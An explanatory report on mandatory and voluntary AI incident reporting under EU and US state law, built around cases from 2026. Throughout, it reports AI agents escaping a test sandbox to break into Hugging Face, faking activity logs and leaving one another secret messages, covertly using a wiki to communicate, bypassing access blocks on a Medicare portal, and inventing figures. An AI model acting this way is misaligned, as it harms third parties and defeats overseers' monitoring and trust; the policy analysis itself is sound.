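# Mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents to government authorities

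## What is an AI incident, and what do voluntary systems record?

Mandatory AI incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or, under some laws, nearly caused it. The duty applies mainly to companies that develop AI systems and sometimes to organisations that use them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such a duty since 2024. Aviation and medical device regulators have run comparable systems for decades. In AI, voluntary systems came before mandatory ones. They consist of public databases, built mostly from news stories, and disclosures that developers choose to make.

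The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how that arrangement works in a serious case. Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some of the usual safeguards. The models got onto the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its production systems to take them. As far as outsiders can tell, no human told them to. OpenAI (2026) described the models as fixated on solving the test and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow goal.

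Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly, in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026. The company said that its own monitoring had detected an intrusion earlier that week, that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack, and that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

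OpenAI supplied that answer on 21 July, naming its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable, unreleased one. OpenAI wrote that its security team had also noticed anomalous activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies' teams made contact. A week later, OpenAI said the models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

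The usual starting point for definitions is the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which published a set in 2024. An AI incident, in its terms, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The definition lists the harms that count:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
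- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of those harms but has not done so.

"Near miss" is an older term from safety engineering, and it is narrower than "hazard". In a near miss, something goes wrong but luck or a working safeguard prevents harm. A hazard can exist before anything goes wrong, so a badly secured test environment is a hazard from the day it is built, even if nothing ever escapes. It would have been a near miss if OpenAI's models had reached the internet and then stopped, or if Hugging Face had blocked them. Instead, they got in and took data, and the company had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials. The breach was therefore an incident, though a mild one if measured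 by injury or money.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the standard argument for why people outside the two companies should be entitled to hear about the breach. Developers know far more than governments do about their systems and how they fail, and they have reasons to hide the worst failures, while the public bears some of the risk. Reports of real events give governments some of this information. They can also settle disagreements that argument alone cannot, which is useful because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. The breach supports the case for reporting because the models did their damage before OpenAI had released one of them to anybody, so an outsider studying only products on the market could not have foreseen it.

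A company can also disclose that an incident occurred without disclosing what happened. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was calling for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. Arnold and Llerena listed what was missing: how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the activity ran before anyone at OpenAI noticed, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how quickly the company alerted those affected.

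Some of the answers came in late August, in a technical report from OpenAI and a separate report from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI had brought in by the end of July. The outside investigation covered how the models behaved. According to Mission Local, it found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigators to an 18-day window, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Most questions about the company therefore went without an independent answer, as one would expect when the subject of an investigation sets its terms.

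### Databases built from the news

The OECD also runs the largest automated tracker of such events, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles from around the world, so nobody has to file a report. It picks out articles about AI going wrong, groups those that concern the same event, and labels each event an incident or a hazard. A language model writes a short justification for each label, which lets readers check the reasoning.

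For example, the OECD's December 2025 entry *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) records OpenAI's warning that its coming models might be able to find unknown software flaws and assist complex intrusions. The monitor labelled this a hazard on the grounds that the risk was credible and no harm had yet occurred. The other fields record the industries concerned (digital security, and IT infrastructure and hosting), the groups affected (business, government and the general public), the kinds of harm (economic or property, reputational, and public interest) and the business function (research and development). Seven months later, the hazard became an incident when OpenAI's own models carried out an intrusion.

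This breadth makes the monitor's counts harder to interpret. In August 2026 the monitor logged a story about OpenAI dissolving the team that oversaw catastrophic risks, and labelled that a hazard too. The OECD reasons in *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) that less oversight plausibly leads to more incidents that harm health, security or communities. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but the same entry lists the harm types as reputational and economic, which doesn't match the reasoning. A count of hazards that includes corporate reorganisations alongside escaped agents mostly measures what newspapers find worth covering. Claims that AI is getting more or less dangerous need to be checked against the monitor's entries before they rely on its counts.

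Sorting news stories is a stopgap for collecting comparable reports from people who know what happened. The OECD published a common framework for such reports in February 2025. Its 29 criteria include the basic facts of the event, the severity of the harm, the economic setting, the data, the model and the task the system was performing. Seven are mandatory and cover the essentials of the event and its harm. The rest are optional, since a member of the public who reports an incident will rarely know what data went into the model. Several criteria match fields in the monitor, so the December 2025 entry shows roughly what a partly completed report looks like. The framework is a non-binding template that governments can adopt so that a report in one country means the same thing in another.

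The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone may submit a published report of an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Editors check each submission against that definition by hand and decide whether it describes a new event or one already in the database. Each new event gets a number, a summary, a date and a list of the parties involved. Further reports on it go under the same number, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident.

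The word "alleged" is important in AI Incident Database entries because the editors do not investigate. Incident 1228 concerns applicants to a home rebuilding programme in the Australian state of New South Wales, whose data ended up in ChatGPT. The entry names OpenAI and ChatGPT as the alleged developer and deployer and lists the applicants among those harmed. It is based on two reports, and anyone can add a response. It dates the event to 12 March 2025, nearly seven months before the state agency disclosed it on 6 October.

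The volunteer-run database's numbering had passed 1,700 by autumn 2026. Its entries are presumably a tiny fraction of what has gone wrong, since an event enters only after somebody has published something about it.

Other catalogues cover ground that the AI Incident Database leaves out:

- **AIAAIC** takes in controversies as well as incidents, among them public disputes over a system that has not demonstrably hurt anyone. Its name stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, and as that suggests, it also covers automated systems that few people would call AI.
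- **AVID**, the AI Vulnerability Database, records weaknesses in models and datasets. A flaw belongs there whether or not it has ever led to harm, much as a register of software bugs lists flaws that no one has yet exploited.
- **MITRE ATLAS** describes how attackers target AI systems, technique by technique, with case studies. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, modelled it on its widely used catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. It also started a scheme in 2024 through which companies can share incidents with one another anonymously.

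The Hugging Face breach fits none of these three very well. It was much more than a controversy, the most important flaws were in ordinary software, and the AI was the attacker.

Unlike any current statutory system, the public databases are open to anyone and include harms far too small for laws about catastrophic risk. Serious incident reports under the EU's rules go to regulators and not to the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. The AI Incident Database has an entry on a $439,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, in which academics found invented references and a misstated court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI and refunded part of the fee. Lawmakers are unlikely to set a 24-hour reporting deadline for invented references, but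 someone studying how AI fails in government work would want to know about them.

Anyone can report an incident, including people with no connection to the developer, and outsiders sometimes find incidents that the developer knows about but hasn't disclosed. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts to a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI conceded the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks.

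### What developers tell each other, and the public

Developers can also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. There is good reason to keep these exchanges private, because a newly found way around a model's safeguards can help attackers as much as it helps rival developers who need to fix the same flaw. But the agreement gives neither regulators nor the public a right to see what members share, and a company in Hugging Face's position cannot count on hearing anything through it.

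Each company has decided for itself what to disclose publicly. OpenAI defended its handling of the wiki case by saying that it had followed a security playbook in the Hugging Face case, where a third party had suffered a breach, and had treated the wiki as another example of misalignment, meaning a model doing something other than what its developers intended. The company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such cases, in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It promised a framework within weeks.

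The framework did appear, on 16 September 2026, together with six new cases. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

| Track | When OpenAI says it will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
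| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later, though an initial notice may come first |

An employee who thinks a case should be made public but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. Security or legal obligations can delay publication of the details on any track.

The reviewers decide whether a case is significant enough to publish. OpenAI says it leans towards publishing when the significance is unclear, and that it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers and with regulators. Arnold and Llerena note that three of the four kinds of event that developers must report under the California, New York and Illinois laws involve actual harm. OpenAI's framework does not require actual harm, and the first six cases reflect this. In one, a model left instructions in its own notes to ignore what its developers told it. In another,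 a model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other people's leaked access keys, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such unflattering cases first.

The slow track is the weak spot because it sets no fixed date for complex cases involving third parties, which are the cases people outside the company most urgently need to know about. It is also unclear how quickly older cases come to light. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, about eleven months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI found the behaviour long after it happened. That would be a different kind of problem, since a disclosure policy cannot cover events that the company has not noticed.

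### The Medicare portal and Gemini

Six days before it published the framework, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, about an incident involving one of its AI agents. While researching public spending on medicines, the agent had got past repeated access blocks and into non-public parts of Medicare's statistics portal, according to the AI Incident Database. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI did not include the case among the six it published on 16 September, and the Australian government told the public about it roughly a week later.

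OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access on 18 June. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) takes its headline from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about the wait. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) collects the dates from the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI. For about two months, nobody at OpenAI knew about the access. The company found it in mid-August while reviewing old test and training runs because of the Hugging Face breach, then investigated for almost four weeks before telling the agency. During those weeks, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who said Altman did not mention it.

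More delays followed on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Someone read the email on 11 September. The agency told Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident would have shortened only the four weeks in the middle. Shortening the two months before that would require better monitoring inside the company, and shortening the twelve days afterwards would require an office whose job is to receive such messages and developers who know its address. OpenAI has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings without waiting for the full investigation.

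Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, an analysis for the Center for European Policy Analysis. In one way this was worse than OpenAI's case, because OpenAI sent its email, though late and badly addressed, without a newspaper asking first.

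None of the databases could have recorded either case sooner. The AI Incident Database correctly dates the Medicare breach to 18 June 2026, but no published report was available to submit until late September. A researcher who searched the database in August for AI agents breaking into government systems would have found nothing about Australia, and might have wrongly concluded that no such breach had happened there.

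Companies also have an incentive not to disclose incidents because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, a company that volunteers information invites more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI's disclosure of six cases led to headlines about misbehaving models. A competitor with six similar cases and no disclosure policy would have avoided those headlines, and the public record would not distinguish it from a company with nothing to report.

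## What must be reported in the European Union?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, creates two duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, or as safety components of regulated products. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. A model is presumed to belong to this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty for high-risk systems is much more detailed, but almost nobody has to comply with it yet. The duty for general-purpose models is only a few lines long, and OpenAI's runaway agents have already tested it.

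### Reporting on high-risk systems

Both duties use the term "serious incident". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
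- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's list resembles the OECD's but has a higher threshold, and it excludes near misses. If a hospital's triage software sends a dying patient home but a nurse catches the mistake in time, the Act doesn't require a report.

The provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the market, must report serious incidents. Under Article 73, it must do so immediately once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. Even if it is still investigating, it must normally report within 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer (whoever uses the system professionally), learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough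 to require a report. It is two days for critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms people across several member states. A provider that does not know enough in time may send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

Reports go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, made an exception for companies that develop both a system and its underlying general-purpose model. With some exclusions, they report to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines also report to the AI Office. For example, if OpenAI sold a hiring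 tool based on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to a national authority.

The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, includes the example of a recruitment system that discards highly qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, so the employer looks only at those who pass. Because the harm is discrimination, it falls under fundamental rights, the only one of the four categories without the word "serious" in it. The draft still limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. One rejected applicant would not be enough, but a filter that rejected women across thousands of applications presumably would be.

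Indirect causes count, and the draft treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The employer's decision about whom to hire is therefore not a defence for the provider. The provider would have a better defence if the employer had used the system in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

An employer that spots the pattern must tell the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours, and then tell the distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes on the provider's duties. If the provider does answer, it has up to 15 days to report, or two days if the system is harming people in the same unlawful way in at least three member states at once.

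The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. But it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has notified the authority. The draft guidance gives software updates and overwritten training data as examples. A provider that wants to retrain a discriminatory filter immediately must therefore notify the authority first. Any delay seems justified by the need to preserve evidence. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the Commission and the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights.

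Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have much less to report under the AI Act. For systems in the listed sensitive areas and for medical devices, they report only breaches of fundamental rights. In another of the Commission's examples, a system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage relies on a proxy for household income, so it keeps cutting off poor areas. Regulators would hear about any major outage under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, which requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. The provider would also have to report the discrimination under the AI Act.

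Narrowing the duty avoids duplicate reports but may leave a gap. Article 73 narrows it only for providers that are themselves subject to the other law. The draft guidance narrows it for all AI systems that help run electricity, gas, water and similar services, although the NIS2 duty will often fall on the utility, not the company that sold it the software. If that company's system causes a lasting blackout, the company might not have to report it to anyone.

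The final guidance could fix this, but it does not appear to have been issued yet. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft and a reporting form on 26 September of that year and invited comments until 7 November. Several of the draft's lists end in blank placeholders. The draft is also out of date in treating machinery as covered by Article 73. The Omnibus has since moved machinery to a separate law, under which the Commission must introduce equivalent rules by 2 August 2028.

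### When the high-risk duty starts

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules, including those on high-risk systems. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed most of the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

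Published summaries disagree about whether the reporting duty was postponed along with other rules for high-risk AI systems. The wording of the law suggests it was not. The amended Article 113, which sets the start dates, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* also gives that date for many regulated products, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says reporting was postponed too.

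But a duty to report on high-risk systems has no effect unless some systems legally count as high-risk, and the rules that decide which ones do are in the postponed part of Chapter III. The European Parliament and Council also rewrote Article 111, which protects products already on sale. If a company places a high-risk system on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act's rules for such systems apply only if the company significantly changes the design after that date. This covers every high-risk system on sale today. A company could also sell a single unit in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without taking on the new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

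Lawmakers required the machinery equivalent of Article 73 to apply by 2 August 2028, and gave alignment with the high-risk rules as a reason. This suggests that they expected incident reporting to start at the same time as the rest of those rules.

The high-risk reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it will apply to little or nothing until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In practice, Latvijas Banka's dates are the ones that matter. A court could decide that the duty already covered a serious accident before then, but it would have to explain why Article 111 did not rule this out.

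### Reporting on general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not delay Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the article requires providers to track serious incidents, document them and report relevant information about them "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and must include possible corrective measures.

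Article 55 does not set a number of days. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware that its model was involved. They mostly match those for high-risk systems:

| Type of incident | High-risk systems (binding) | General-purpose models (voluntary Code) |
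|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harms to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The company must send an interim report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against reporting.

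A developer that has not signed the Code must still report, but it has to show in some other way that it did so without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains.

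### Hugging Face and the German wiki

OpenAI told the AI Office and the public that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Act required reporting of this incident but may not require it for future ones.

The breach doesn't clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure broke down. The compromised machines are hard to count as serious harm to property. The theft of personal data might violate fundamental rights law, but the losses that Hugging Face described were limited.

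The Code's five-day category fits much better. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and cases in which the model copies out its own weights. OpenAI signed the Code, so it had promised to report such breaches whether or not the Act required it.

The harder question is whether a voluntary code can add a fifth kind of harm to the Act's list of four. The best argument that it can is that the list may not strictly apply to models. The draft guidance says that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, and it refers providers of general-purpose models to the Code and to separate Commission guidelines. On this view, the Act leaves the term undefined for models, so the Commission has some room to define it. The opposing view is that a term defined in a law has the same meaning throughout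 it, so the Act doesn't require a report of a break-in that leads to none of the four harms. Neither the Code nor the guidelines are binding, so they can't settle the matter.

The case for mandatory reporting is weaker for the German wiki incident. OpenAI's agents took over the dormant site for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. The Next Web concluded that misbehaviour with no concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. The incident also seems to fall outside the Code's cybersecurity category, unless posting to the wiki counts as a serious breach.

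OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission anyway. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that the report had arrived but would not say when. Nobody has explained which obligation it was meant to satisfy. Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

The missing date matters because OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks when the public found out in early September. If OpenAI filed in August, the AI Office may have heard in reasonable time without the public knowing. If OpenAI waited until outside researchers had published their findings, the delay is hard to defend, assuming that it was required to report at all. The filing doesn't prove that it was, because a company facing a regulator with new powers to fine it has good reason to file when in doubt.

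### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

Even if a break-in counts as a serious incident, a developer can argue that the Act did not yet apply to the model. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. On the simplest reading, Article 55 did not apply to that model, and OpenAI told the AI Office about it as a courtesy.

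The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs its intended job. OpenAI meant to keep this test inside the laboratory, so the models' escape probably does not make it a real-world test under the Act.

An argument from the law's purpose is more persuasive. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Exempting research makes sense while it stays contained, but much less sense once it damages someone else's computers. But Article 2 does not say that the exemption ends when containment fails.

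The Commission has also suggested, in comments to MLex, that a developer's internal use of a model, including for testing, might itself count as placing it on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, which requires a company to supply the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission has some support from Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which treats a model used for purely internal processes as outside the market in some circumstances but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts can use a recital to interpret the Act's articles, but not to override them.

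The Commission plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, said this was "not enough for legal certainty". His complaint is fair, because a company with a two-day or five-day reporting deadline needs to know in advance whether the law covers its test.

The Commission may not need any of these arguments for the Hugging Face breach, because the attack also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time, an exemption for work before release would not cover its part in the attack. The Commission would need the arguments for an incident involving only unreleased models, and developers have good reason to test their most capable models before releasing them.

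### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office has so far asked companies questions but has not opened a formal case. By 7 September 2026, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. MLex described the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One of the security questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

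Virkkunen did not name any companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

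The Commission has not called this an investigation, though Euronews did. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

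Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act separately requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. The research exemption could still block a case on that basis, but the Commission would not have to show that breaking into another company's computers is a serious incident.

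## What must be reported in the United States?

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents. The binding duties are in state laws, and California's is the model for the others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill in 2024 and signed a much narrower one in 2025. New York and Illinois then adopted essentially the same narrow definition of a reportable incident.

### The version Newsom vetoed

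The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

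Nobody had to get hurt. An event qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to involve at least one of the following:

- a model doing something on its own that no user had requested
- theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
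- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm

Many near misses would have met this definition. If a dangerous model had escaped its test environment but engineers had stopped it before it reached anyone else's computers, the developer would probably have had to report the incident.

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom calling the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical", Mission Local reported. Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024 and convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, wrote his next bill to carry out the group's recommendations.

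### What SB 53 requires

That bill, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

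- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour

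A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

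The thresholds are uneven. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if even one person is injured, although the law does not define loss of control. But if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft if nobody had been injured yet. This is odd, since the point of reporting such a theft is to allow action before someone uses the model.

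Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing days before the bill passed, lists the changes that legislators had made to satisfy opponents. They had limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some broader wording remains in the law's whistleblower provisions, where the definition of a critical safety incident includes weight theft that causes only property damage or loss.

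A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so except in deception cases, the 24 hours cannot begin until somebody has been harmed.

The report can be very short. Cal OES's form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The EU's voluntary Code, by contrast, calls for regular updates and a final report.

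Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The agency must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year for the Legislature and the Governor. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so a summary that hides their identities may have to omit most of what readers would want to know.

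Under California's SB 53, only the state Attorney General can sue over a missed report, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

Large developers have a second duty that could matter more in practice. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set, they must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, even if no incident has occurred. The summaries cover only what the company decided to assess, and the public cannot see them either.

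### Did SB 53 cover the Hugging Face breach?

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could only have been reportable as deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena analyzed it under that part of the definition in July 2026 and found it uncertain whether the breach met any of the required elements. Evidence that emerged in August strengthens the case that it met some of them.

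**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** In July, outsiders did not know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide anything. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like deception, unless the law requires proof of what a model intended.

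**Subverting controls or monitoring.** OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out. OpenAI could argue that the law covers only deception used to defeat controls, and that the agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The faked logs weaken this argument, because a developer relies on logs to monitor its agents.

The behaviour must occur **outside a test designed to elicit it**. This incident happened during a test, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking skills, not to see whether agents would falsify records or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met, and that seems right.

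**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The argument for reporting is weakest here. Arnold and Llerena considered an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries to be far from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. But the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes both an autonomous cyberattack and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both, so the breach fell short only in scale. Whether it demonstrated a "materially increased" risk depends on the baseline, which SB 53 doesn't specify. A company that already expected its models to be capable of this could say that it had learned nothing new about the risk.

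Cal OES decided that the breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its homeland security division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The hearing took place about two weeks before METR published its findings on the logs. A spokesperson later said that the law was not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company.

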